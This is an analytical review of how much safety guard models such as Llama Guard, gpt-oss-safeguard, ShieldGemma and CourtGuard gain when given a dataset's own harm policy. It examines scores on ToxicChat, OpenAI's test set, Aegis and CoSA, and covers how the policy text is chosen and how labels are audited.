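This makes the per-category test a stricter check on whether the guard applies the supplied definition. A guard that detects harm only in general terms can do well at safe-or-unsafe labelling without telling one category from another. Llama Guard had to rely on OpenAI's text for distinctions that its own taxonomy lacks, such as graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. Adding examples also reduced the shortfall on this test.

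Part of the drop occurs because each category has fewer unsafe texts than the whole set, which lowers the score that even random guessing would get. Random guessing would score 0.31 on the whole set, which has 522 unsafe texts, but 0.03 on a category with 50. OpenAI's 2022 model also scored lower on single categories, even though OpenAI had trained it on them. Seven of its eight category scores were below the 0.856 that Inan and colleagues report for the API on the combined task.

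### Llama Guard on ToxicChat

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat too, again with the dataset's taxonomy and a brief description in the prompt. The AUPRC was 0.626, against 0.945 for the prompts in Meta's own test set. It is tempting to read the difference of 0.319 as the part of the policy mismatch that the prompt failed to repair. The scores of the other tools are a reason for doubt:

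| | Meta's test prompts | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe items | about 48% | 31% | 7% |
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's API | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

All three tools did worst on ToxicChat, even though each has a different policy. Their policies may all fit ToxicChat badly, but the dataset also has far fewer unsafe items than the others, which lowers AUPRC even for a guard that judges every dataset equally well.

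To see why, take a guard that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones on every dataset. If a share $\pi$ of the items is unsafe, its precision is

$$\frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

On Meta's prompts, where $\pi = 0.48$, precision is 0.94. It falls to 0.88 on OpenAI's test set and 0.55 on ToxicChat. The guard makes errors at the same rate on all three datasets, but ToxicChat has about 13 safe inputs for every toxic one, so false positives make up a larger share of the inputs it flags. Precision also falls at other thresholds, which lowers AUPRC because it averages precision over all of them.

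The comparison favours Meta's test set in other ways. Meta trained Llama Guard on the rest of the same collection, while ToxicChat's texts came from another source and some of its labels came from Perspective API. ToxicChat's harm policy is also hard to supply because Lin and colleagues settled conflicting annotations by discussion, and a brief description in a prompt can't convey what they decided.

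Inan and colleagues report no ToxicChat score under Llama Guard's default policy, so neither the gain from the target policy nor the share of accuracy it recovers can be calculated from their results. Ghosh and colleagues later published a score of 0.664 with the default taxonomy, which is higher than the 0.626 with ToxicChat's own. Taken at face value, supplying the target policy lowered the guard's score by 0.038. But the two scores come from separate implementations, and Ghosh and colleagues present theirs as a slightly better reproduction of the published result, without discussing the change of taxonomy. Running both policies through the same code would show whether ToxicChat's taxonomy helped or hurt Llama Guard.

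## How much do later guard models gain?

Few evaluators since 2023 have published scores for the same guard under both its default policy and a target policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test a guard under a single policy, citing the Llama Guard family as an example. That is not quite true of the original Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues also tested with OpenAI's categories, but it fits most later work.

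The clearest later test comes from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), which replaced Llama Guard 4's default policy with the benchmark's own. The guard's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, rose slightly on one split of the data, from 0.913 to 0.928, and barely changed on another, from 0.803 to 0.802.

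Other evaluators supplied a policy but published no run with the default one. OpenAI did this in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), as did Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which compares guards that reason before their verdict with guards that don't, using the same custom policies for both. A dash in the table marks a missing run.

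| Guard | Dataset | Policy supplied | Score with it | Score with the default policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Agent transcripts, one split | The benchmark's list | AUC 0.928 | AUC 0.913 | Pramod and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | Agent transcripts, another split | The benchmark's list | AUC 0.802 | AUC 0.803 | Pramod and colleagues |
| Llama Guard (2023) | Aegis test set | None | – | AUPRC 0.930 | *AEGIS* |
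| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI's test set | OpenAI's internal policies | F1 0.829 | – | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI's test set | OpenAI's internal policies | F1 0.829 | – | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | ToxicChat | A short prompt by OpenAI | F1 0.793 | – | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | ToxicChat | A short prompt by OpenAI | F1 0.799 | – | OpenAI |
| ShieldGemma 9B | OpenAI's test set | OpenAI's original definitions | AUPRC 0.907 | – | *ShieldGemma* |
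| ShieldGemma 9B | ToxicChat | None | – | AUPRC 0.782 | *ShieldGemma* |
| Llama 3.1 8B guard, no reasoning | CoSA | Custom policies | F1 0.818 | – | Sreedhar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B guard, reasoning | CoSA | Custom policies | F1 0.882 | – | Sreedhar and colleagues |

Only the first two rows have both scores. The three measures also differ, so the numbers can't be ranked down a column.

### Llama Guard 4 under two policies

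Pramod and colleagues test guards on transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The guard scores each of the agent's messages by the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe", and the transcript's score is the highest of these. They run Llama Guard 4 once with its native MLCommons categories in the prompt and once with their own list of categories instead, which they insert through the guard's chat template, the code that assembles the prompt.

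With its native categories, the guard put a harmful and a harmless transcript in the wrong order 8.7% of the time on the first split. With the new list, the figure was 7.2%. The swap therefore removed about a sixth of the ordering errors:

$$\frac{0.928-0.913}{1-0.913} = \frac{0.015}{0.087} \approx 17\%$$

The denominator here uses a perfect score instead of the best score Llama Guard 4 could reach, so the result is not a recovered share. The 0.015 is a gain in AUC, while the 0.010 that the original Llama Guard gained from OpenAI's categories is in AUPRC. The two gains are not directly comparable because AUPRC, unlike AUC, depends on the proportion of harmful items in a dataset.

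The gain on the first split may be real. Pramod and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for three monitors made by prompting an ordinary language model. One had an AUC of 0.921, close to Llama Guard 4's, with a 95% interval of 0.910 to 0.932. If Llama Guard 4's scores are about as uncertain, each could be off by about 0.01, but some of that error cancels out in the difference because both runs used the same transcripts. On the other split, the change of 0.001 is far too small to be meaningful.

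Formatting had an effect of similar size, which makes a gain of 0.015 from a new policy less impressive. Llama Guard 4 accepts only alternating user and assistant turns, so the researchers had to join some neighbouring messages. To check whether this harmed the guard, they reformatted a sample of transcripts, keeping each message separate and adding neutral filler turns in between. With this format, the guard's AUC fell by 0.012 on one type of transcript and did not change on the other.

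The benchmark's list is also only loosely a target policy, because annotators didn't use it to assign the labels. The labels record whether the agent pursued a harmful goal, and they come from earlier datasets and from how the researchers generated the transcripts. A guard that followed the list perfectly could still disagree with some labels.

The list may have affected the guard even though the result on the other split was flat. The guard may have improved on some harms and worsened on others, or the list may have shifted all the scores without changing their order.

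Swaps like this one are technically easy because vLLM, a widely used library for running language models, lets an evaluator pass new categories and definitions to Llama Guard 4 as a setting. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses this setting to run the guard on social media posts under two policies, the guard's own and that of the social network Bluesky. The paper also tests Shieldstral, a newer guard trained to accept changing policies. For each post, Shieldstral receives the whole Bluesky policy ten times, each time with a question about one of the policy's ten harm labels.

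### A broader policy in CourtGuard

Suleymanov and colleagues changed the policy in CourtGuard, a more elaborate system that retrieves passages from policy documents and then has language models debate over two rounds whether the content violates the policies. They compared a version that used only MLCommons's policy with one that also used OpenAI's policies. With gpt-oss-20b as the underlying model, adding OpenAI's policies raised accuracy by 4.7% on JailJudge, one of their test sets.

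Both versions used the same debate procedure, so the extra documents are the likely cause. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that the coverage of the policy documents limits how well the system can do. However, JailJudge's labels aren't based on OpenAI's policies, so this comparison doesn't test the target policy. A longer list of prohibitions also gives the system more reasons to flag content. If the system had been missing many unsafe items, becoming stricter could raise its accuracy whether or not the added rules matched the annotators' definition.

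### The missing run in AEGIS

For *AEGIS*, Ghosh and colleagues built their own dataset, with a taxonomy of 13 main harm categories. They report two of the three scores needed to calculate a recovered share. On their test set of 1,199 items, the original Llama Guard with Meta's default taxonomy had an AUPRC of 0.930. After they fine-tuned it on 11,000 items labelled under the Aegis taxonomy, with that taxonomy in the prompt, the AUPRC rose to 0.941. The 2023 experiment lacked a reference score like this fine-tuned one. *AEGIS* does not include the third score, which would come from running the original Llama Guard with the Aegis taxonomy in its prompt.

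If the fine-tuned score is close to the guard's ceiling, the missing run could have gained only about 0.011 in AUPRC. In F1 it could have gained far more:

| Guard on the Aegis test set | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default taxonomy | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned, ambiguous items counted as unsafe | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned, ambiguous items counted as safe | 0.941 | 0.76 |

The original guard already ranked most unsafe items above most safe ones. Its low F1 suggests that its threshold for calling an item unsafe was wrong for this dataset, and changing the threshold might have fixed that without any policy text.

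The two fine-tuned versions show how much that line matters. The Aegis annotators could mark ambiguous items as "Needs Caution". One version learned to treat these items as unsafe, the other as safe. On OpenAI's test set, the first had an F1 score of 0.68 and the second 0.77, but they ranked items about equally well, with AUPRCs of 0.844 and 0.847.

A new policy in the prompt could shift F1 in the same way without teaching the guard a new definition of harm.

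### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard with the ordinary gpt-oss models it was made from, the company's internal tool Safety Reasoner, and the general reasoning model gpt-5-thinking.

| Model | F1, OpenAI's test set | F1, ToxicChat | Accuracy on several internal policies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.829 | 0.793 | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.804 | 0.767 | 32.5% |
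| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.787 | 0.759 | 32.1% |
| Safety Reasoner | 0.828 | 0.813 | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.798 | 0.810 | 43.2% |

On the public datasets, the larger safeguard model beat its untuned counterpart by 0.025 and 0.026, and the smaller one beat its counterpart by 0.042 and 0.040. Because all of these models received a policy, those differences measure what the additional training contributed and don't show how much the policy raised the scores.

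A baseline is harder to choose for gpt-oss-safeguard than for Llama Guard, because OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to work from whatever policy the developer supplies, with no standard list of categories. An evaluator could ask it whether the content is unsafe, or give it another organisation's policy, such as the MLCommons categories. OpenAI published results for neither option. The untuned gpt-oss-20b reached 0.787 on OpenAI's test set, so a general model given a policy does fairly well there. But large language models learn a good deal about hate speech and sexual content before they see a policy, so some of that score would surely remain without one.

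The policies OpenAI supplied also differed somewhat from the target policies. For its own test set, OpenAI used its internal policies and adapted one of them to account for changes since 2022. A guard that followed these policies faithfully could still lose points wherever else they differ from the 2022 taxonomy. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on some of its internal policies, so the score measures how well OpenAI's idea of toxicity matches ToxicChat's labels. A prompt based on the definition that Lin and colleagues gave their annotators might score higher or lower.

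Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI notes that the gap between 0.829 and 0.828 on its test set is not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model scored 0.006 higher than the 120-billion-parameter one, which is more likely due to chance than to its smaller size.

Training made a much larger difference on OpenAI's internal test, where it raised accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller. In this test a model receives several policies at once, and OpenAI counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. This rule magnifies differences in per-policy accuracy. If each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, the larger model's rise from 32.5% to 46.3% would correspond to a rise from about 80% to about 86% per policy (because $0.86^5 \approx 0.47$), a gain of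 about 6 points.

Even so, the training may matter more on the internal policies than on the public datasets. The public datasets mostly cover familiar harms, which gpt-oss can recognise without special training. Internal policies probably contain more unusual distinctions that a model has to get from the policy text. OpenAI did not test this. Running each public dataset without a policy would be an easy first test.

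### ShieldGemma

Google tested ShieldGemma with only one policy on each dataset, so its results don't show how much switching to the target policy changes accuracy. For OpenAI's test set, the team used OpenAI's original category definitions, partly because ShieldGemma does not directly predict self-harm as a separate category. For ToxicChat, they kept ShieldGemma's six default harm types, which they considered a good enough match for different aspects of that dataset's definition.

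| Guard | AUPRC, OpenAI's test set | AUPRC, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | 0.847 | 0.626 |

*ShieldGemma* reports that its 9B model beats the original Llama Guard by an average of 10.8 points on these two datasets. The lead is larger on ToxicChat (15.6 points) than on OpenAI's test set (6.0 points), even though Llama Guard's prompt for ToxicChat included that dataset's taxonomy and ShieldGemma was given only its own categories.

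A guard with a mismatched policy thus beat a guard with the target policy by a wide margin. The guards differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence against supplying the target policy. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, a newer base model than Llama Guard's Llama 2, and Google trained it on largely synthetic data designed to be varied and adversarial. The result does suggest that an evaluator who can choose between guards may gain more from a better guard than from a better-matched policy. The original Llama Guard gained 0.035 on OpenAI's test set from OpenAI's descriptions and examples, and Llama Guard 4 gained at most 0.015 in AUC.

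ShieldGemma's 9B model has an F1 of 0.821 on OpenAI's test set, almost level with gpt-oss-safeguard's 0.829. But Google reports "optimal" F1, the F1 at the threshold that gives the highest score on the test data. Anyone using the guard on new content would have to choose a threshold beforehand and would probably get a slightly lower F1. gpt-oss-safeguard outputs a label directly, so its F1 was not raised by choosing a threshold on the test data.

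### Reasoning guards on custom policies

Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia used two newer benchmarks that pair content with policies that differ from the usual harm taxonomies. DynaGuardrail has policies on general AI safety, prompt injection, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA (Controllable Safety Alignment) describes settings in which the ordinary rules don't apply. For example, a game may allow slurs, and a film company or law firm may need graphic descriptions of violence. A guard that relies on what it learned about harm in training should do badly on CoSA, because some of CoSA's policies contradict that training.

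The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's training data in several ways. One version learned to output only the label. For the reasoning versions, DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, wrote an explanation of each correct label, and the researchers trained Llama to produce the explanation and then the label. The scores below are F1.

| Training | Reasons at test time | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Average |
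|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | no | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Full explanations | yes | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Full explanations, only 500 examples | yes | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| One-sentence explanations | yes | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Half with explanations, half without | no | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Half with explanations, half without | yes | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The reasoning guard averages 0.033 higher than the labels-only guard, a relative gain of about 4%. Nearly all of the difference comes from CoSA, where the gain was 0.064. The gain on DynaGuardrail was 0.005, which is about how much scores on the standard safety benchmarks varied from run to run.

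We can't tell from this comparison whether reasoning itself helps a guard apply an unfamiliar policy, because the two guards were also trained differently. The reasoning guard learned from explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, a model about eighty times its size, while the other guard saw only labels. DeepSeek-R1 had received the dataset's taxonomy and the correct answer before writing each explanation, so the reasoning guard saw thousands of worked examples of a policy being applied. Those examples might have improved its judgment even if it never wrote out any reasoning at test time.

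The model with mixed training can run with or without reasoning, so we can separate the effect of reasoning at test time from the effect of training on explanations. Turning reasoning on raised its CoSA score from 0.832 to 0.865 and lowered its DynaGuardrail score from 0.877 to 0.870, an average gain of 0.013. This is the best estimate of what reasoning at test time contributes. With reasoning off, the model still beat the labels-only guard by 0.010 on average, so some of the benefit came from training on the explanations.

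The length of the explanations also mattered on CoSA. Shortening them from about 300 tokens to one sentence of about 15 tokens lowered the score there by 0.045, but made no difference on the standard benchmarks, where both versions averaged 0.841. This fits the idea that applying an unusual policy takes more reasoning than recognising familiar harm. But reasoning without guard training didn't help on CoSA, where a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.822, the same as the untuned Llama 3.1 8B.

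The choice of training data had as large an effect as reasoning did. Sreedhar and colleagues trained two reasoning guards the same way on different data, and the one trained on WildGuard's data scored 0.882 on CoSA, while the one trained on Aegis 2.0 scored 0.848. These two effects are therefore hard to separate when comparing one company's reasoning guard with another's non-reasoning guard. WildGuard itself, for instance, averaged only 0.688 on the custom policies, but its standard prompt has no place for a policy, so its low score is a poor measure of what reasoning adds.

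These runs don't show how much the policies themselves helped, because the table has no run in which a guard judged CoSA under WildGuard's taxonomy. That baseline would be especially informative because the default policy should fail on CoSA wherever the setting permits something normally forbidden. On OpenAI's test set, a guard can score high using its built-in definition of harm, so the target policy has little room to improve the score.

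Benchmarks for custom policies do not all test the same skill. *SafePyramid* (2026) notes that guards with user-supplied policies "differ in what policy handling means" and in what output they should produce. In its benchmark, a guard must identify every rule that a conversation violates. Separate tests measure whether the guard understands single rules, resolves dependencies between rules and adapts to new contexts. A guard that scores well on DynaGuardrail may have shown only that it understands single rules.

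### Tests by outside researchers

Most of the scores above come from the guards' own developers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is an outside comparison of 14 open guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard. It uses 79,331 samples from four datasets, covering eight harm categories. A four-billion-parameter guard from the Qwen family had the highest recall, about 84%.

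Qwen3Guard judges by a fixed taxonomy, and the other guards' ability to read a policy gave them no obvious advantage over it on familiar harms. However, recall alone doesn't penalize false positives, so a guard that flags everything scores 100%. Each of the four datasets also has its own definition of harm, so the combined labels don't follow a single target policy.

Other researchers fix the policy and vary the model. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter meant to stop sensitive data from leaking through AI coding tools, tests gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and three general-purpose models with the same policy on the same 927 prompts. This comparison can show which model applies the policy best, but not how any of them would have done without it.

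CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter guard from the company Zentropi, takes any written policy and a text, and outputs 0 or 1. Its developers wanted to test it on public benchmarks, but *CoPE* (2025) reports that most of those benchmarks do not disclose the guidelines their annotators received. Others give an instruction as vague as "label hate speech" without defining it. The developers therefore built their own evaluation, in which the same text can have different correct labels under different policies. An evaluator who wants to run a policy swap on a public dataset faces the same problem, because the annotators' guidelines may be unavailable or may never have been detailed enough to guide a guard.

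## What text should stand in for the dataset's policy?

To supply a target policy, an evaluator needs a text to paste into the prompt. For most datasets no finished text exists, so the evaluator has to choose one or write it. There are four main options:

| Text | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Category names | Labels such as "harassment" | The guard falls back on its own definitions |
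| Published definitions | A sentence or short paragraph per category | Few boundaries or exceptions |
| Annotators' full instructions | The rules, exceptions and examples the annotators worked from | Rarely public, and silent on what annotators settled in discussion |
| A reconstruction | The evaluator's own text, based on a paper, a public policy or similar rules | May include rules the annotators never used |

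These texts differ greatly in length. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the social network Bluesky describes its content labels in 242 words, but its whole policy, including the principles and enforcement rules, has 3,014. Meta's policy has 26,298.

Even a long public policy may omit the rules that moderators use. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers instead used those of Hive, a vendor whose software automatically applies some of Bluesky's labels. Adding these rules to the label descriptions raised F1 for all the general-purpose models they tested, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. However, annotators judged only 27 of the 1,000 random test posts unsafe, so catching one more unsafe post raises recall by almost four points.

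Public policies also contain rules that no guard can apply to a single item. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, excludes procedural, legal and account-level rules, and rules that depend on private signals. An evaluator who reconstructs a target policy from a platform's terms should leave these rules out too.

An evaluator also needs the version of the policy that the annotators used, because relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes.

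### What OpenAI and CourtGuard supplied

For the public scores in its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI reconstructed both datasets' policies. It adapted internal policies for its 2022 dataset and wrote a short prompt by hand for ToxicChat. OpenAI knew its own 2022 rules far better than it could know ToxicChat's. The report includes neither policy text, so outsiders can't check how closely they match the labels.

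Another test of the same model on ToxicChat shows how badly a policy can fit a dataset. With OpenAI's prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 0.799, but Suleymanov and colleagues measured 0.32 on a sample of 270 items using a policy based on the MLCommons standard. Under their policy, the model had to judge the chatbot's response and use the user's prompt only as context, while ToxicChat's annotators labelled the user's message. If a user makes a toxic request and the chatbot refuses, the message is labelled toxic, but the correct verdict under the supplied policy is "safe".

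The samples and harm definitions also differed, so the 0.48 gap doesn't measure the effect of that one instruction. Still, a target policy must specify which part of the conversation the guard should judge, as well as what counts as harm.

### Does a more detailed policy help?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, kept the model fixed and varied the text in its prompt. They tested each of the five top-level categories of OpenAI's 2022 dataset separately, using that category's unsafe texts and the dataset's safe ones. They gave the policies to two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, rather than to guard models.

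The simplest text was OpenAI's published definition of the category, a single sentence. A second version used three safe and three unsafe examples, drawn at random. The other two were longer policies written by AI systems that began with the definition and searched the web. One of these systems was OpenAI's general research agent. The other was the researchers' own, Deep Policy Research (DPR), which works in a loop:

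1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes search queries about gaps in the current draft.
2. It extracts candidate rules from the results, drops irrelevant ones and merges duplicates.
3. It groups the rules under headings and uses this outline to plan the next search.

DPR runs the loop three times. The table gives F1 averaged over the five categories.

| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
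|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy by OpenAI's research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy by DPR | 0.792 | 0.831 |

Compared with the definition alone, DPR's policies raised average F1 by 0.040 for Llama and 0.021 for Qwen. Llama's F1 fell slightly on sexual content, from 0.916 to 0.910, and Qwen's fell on hate, from 0.817 to 0.811, although Wu and colleagues describe an improvement in every category. More than three quarters of Qwen's total gain came from harassment, where F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.752. OpenAI's definition of harassment, content that may "torment or annoy" real people, leaves much to interpretation. On sexual content, both models already scored above 0.91 with the one-sentence definition, so they had little room to improve.

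DPR took the extra detail in its rules from sources such as Wikipedia, news sites and scholarly articles, not from OpenAI. Some of the rules are strange. One rule for violence warns about idioms such as "kill two birds with one stone". A rule for self-harm covers instructions for hiding injuries. DPR derived it from a senator's press release about a chatbot that told a child how to cover a bruise before a visit from Child Protective Services.

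Three senior content reviewers who rated the rules judged self-harm rules too vague to use in 44 of 125 clarity ratings and irrelevant to the category in 37 of 125 relevance ratings. Both models' F1 on self-harm still went up, so a better score is weak evidence that a reconstructed policy matches the annotators' rules. The longer text may have made the models stricter or more lenient in a way that happened to match the labels, or it may have helped just by mentioning common kinds of harm.

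Length alone is a less likely explanation. In *PolicyGuard*, a test of filters for data leaks, irrelevant text of similar length to the policy raised the false positive rate from 1.6% with no policy to 13.8%. Wu and colleagues did not run such a control.

### Expert-written rules

The experiment on OpenAI's dataset did not include an expert-written policy. Wu and colleagues tested one on an in-house set of adverts (three of them work at Taboola, an advertising company). The model, GPT-4o, had to predict whether each advert complied with the in-house policy, which makes this policy a true target policy. They replaced one section of it at a time and left the rest in the prompt. These are the F1 scores they report for single responses:

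| Text for the section | Misrepresentative | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.68 |
| One sentence | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 | 0.69 |
| DPR's rules | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 | 0.75 |
| Expert-written rules | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 | 0.85 |

The expert-written section raised the average by 0.17, several times what any guard in the earlier comparisons gained from changing the policy. The single sentence achieved about 8% of the expert section's gain, and DPR's rules about 45%.

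Many of the expert rules would be hard to guess. For example, an advert may show a coffin, but not a coffin entering a furnace. Marijuana leaves and sensationalised stories about the Amish are also forbidden. The finance rules depend on the company's own compliance language, and DPR recovered only 29% of the gap on them. On OpenAI's categories, a model can rely on a general idea of hate or violence.

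The advert test sets seem to be small. The scores in the offensive column are all multiples of 1/28 and those in the misrepresentative column are multiples of 1/77, which suggests 28 and 77 adverts. F1 scores would not normally follow this pattern, so the figures may be accuracies. By the same arithmetic, the expert section corrected a net 38 of 114 finance adverts but only two of the 77 misrepresentative ones. The finance gain is far too large to be noise, but the misrepresentative gain could easily be noise.

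### Examples in place of rules

Llama Guard did better on OpenAI's dataset when its prompt included descriptions and examples, but Wu and colleagues' models did worse with six random examples than with a single sentence. The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. The Bluesky researchers tried random, prototypical and contextual examples of earlier decisions. With the best of these methods, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, compared with 0.60 with written instructions, but using the examples cost about three times as much and took about three times as long.

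*Case as Judge* (2026) replaces the written policy with a library of labelled cases. Its system, CaseLaw, retrieves cases similar to the new item and classifies it by a vote of their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library without changing the models. This approach could suit a dataset whose annotators followed unwritten rules, since their decisions are the only record of those rules. But the cases must come from outside the test set.

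### Length and layout

OpenAI advises keeping a gpt-oss-safeguard policy to 400 to 600 tokens, but its user guide gives no scores, datasets or comparison of lengths to support this. For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each category's policy to 300 to 600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples each of violating and permitted content. It also recommends clear headings, borderline examples, and stating the answer format near the top and again near the end.

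At roughly four tokens to three words, 600 tokens is about 450 words. Bluesky's label descriptions would fit, but its full policy would take about 4,000 tokens. Meta's would take about 35,000, well beyond the 10,000 or so that OpenAI says the model can handle.

The published experiments don't settle how much to cut. The Bluesky researchers got better results with a policy much longer than OpenAI's recommended range, though they used other models. When they asked two of those models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. Some rules may have gone uncited because no post in the sample called for them, so this doesn't prove that an evaluator could safely delete half of the policy.

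Wu and colleagues also tested a summarised version of DPR's rules on the adverts. The average barely changed with single responses (0.746, from 0.754) and rose slightly with a majority vote over ten responses (0.78, from 0.77). For CourtGuard, Suleymanov and colleagues condensed the 53-page MLCommons standard to five pages, but did not test the full version. The system then retrieves three passages of up to 1,024 characters each, very roughly 750 tokens in all.

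A summary can drop a rare exception that decides a borderline item. Its rewording can also change verdicts, even if the meaning stays the same. An evaluator who has to shorten a target policy should test versions of at least two lengths and report the results for each.

### Several policies at once

The scores on OpenAI's internal multi-policy test look poor because a single wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong, so errors accumulate.

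If a model labels an item correctly under each policy with probability $p$, and its errors under $k$ policies are independent, its chance of getting the whole item right is

$$A = p^k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = A^{1/k}$$

OpenAI does not disclose $k$. The table gives the accuracy per policy that each score would imply for several values.

| Policies in the prompt | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (46.3%) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (43.6%) | gpt-5-thinking (43.2%) |
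|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 84.7% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

With five policies, the 3.1-point lead of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b over gpt-5-thinking shrinks to 1.2 points per policy.

Independence is only a convenient assumption. Errors probably cluster on difficult items, in which case accuracy per policy is lower than in the table. With five policies, the 46.3% is compatible with an average accuracy per policy anywhere from 46.3%, if all the errors fall on the same items, to 89.3%, if no item has more than one error:

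$$1 - \frac{1-0.463}{5} \approx 0.893$$

The 46.3% accuracy also can't be compared with the F1 of 0.829 that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b reached on OpenAI's public dataset, because accuracy counts safe content that a model correctly passes and F1 does not. If 40% of the items in a multi-policy test violated none of the policies, a model that always answered "no violation" would have an accuracy of 40%, close to the real models' results, but an F1 of zero.

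OpenAI reports that adding policies to a prompt slightly lowers accuracy. Its published results can't show by how much, because they include no run with each internal policy on its own. An evaluator who wants to put eight category policies into one prompt should compare that with running each policy separately.

### Labels that contradict the policy

Even with a good target policy, a guard's verdicts will still differ from some of the dataset's labels. Suleymanov and colleagues audited the labels in their benchmark samples that differed from CourtGuard's verdicts, using the MLCommons and OpenAI policies as the standard. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. The audit changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.44% (39 of 270) in their ToxicChat sample.

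Some of the original labels look wrong. BeaverTails has an "unsafe" label on a factual answer about whether a pellet gun or a BB gun would hurt more. In other cases, the new label is questionable. An attack prompt in HarmBench, a jailbreaking benchmark, asked how to find "chop shops", where thieves dismantle stolen cars. The response suggested contacting the police, the motor vehicle department and local junkyards. HarmBench's label was "safe", but the auditors changed it to "unsafe" because they considered the response actionable guidance.

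Suleymanov and colleagues call some of these disagreements label noise, but they also say that a changed label does not mean the original benchmark is wrong. In some of the ToxicChat conversations they relabelled, the response was empty, which they counted as safe because it can't enable harm. In others, the chatbot had refused a jailbreaking attempt. Neither reason makes the original labels incorrect, because ToxicChat's annotators were labelling the user's message. BeaverTails' categories include controversial political topics, which the MLCommons standard treats differently. BeaverTails' annotators also agreed with one another on only 81.68% of safety labels, so many items were already borderline.

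The audit also favoured CourtGuard, since the auditors reviewed only its disagreements with the dataset and had its reasoning in front of them.

| System | ToxicChat F1 before | ToxicChat F1 after | BeaverTails F1 before | BeaverTails F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (gpt-oss-20b, two rounds) | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

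CourtGuard's accuracy on ToxicChat rose from 0.72 to 0.86. That increase matches the share of labels that changed, so nearly every change turned one of CourtGuard's errors into a correct answer. If CourtGuard and the dataset had made the same mistake on an item, the audit would have missed it. The new scores therefore do not rank the systems fairly.

### Telling a missing rule from a wrong label

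When a guard follows the supplied text and still disagrees with a label, the annotators may have used a rule that the text lacks, or they may have broken their own rule. Better policy text can fix only the first problem.

ToxicChat labels jailbreaking prompts as toxic, but a guard given only a definition of offensive language would pass them because the policy is missing a rule. These disagreements would share an obvious feature, and adding one sentence to the policy could remove most of them. Wrong labels show no such pattern, and if two nearly identical insults have opposite labels, no policy will make both labels correct.

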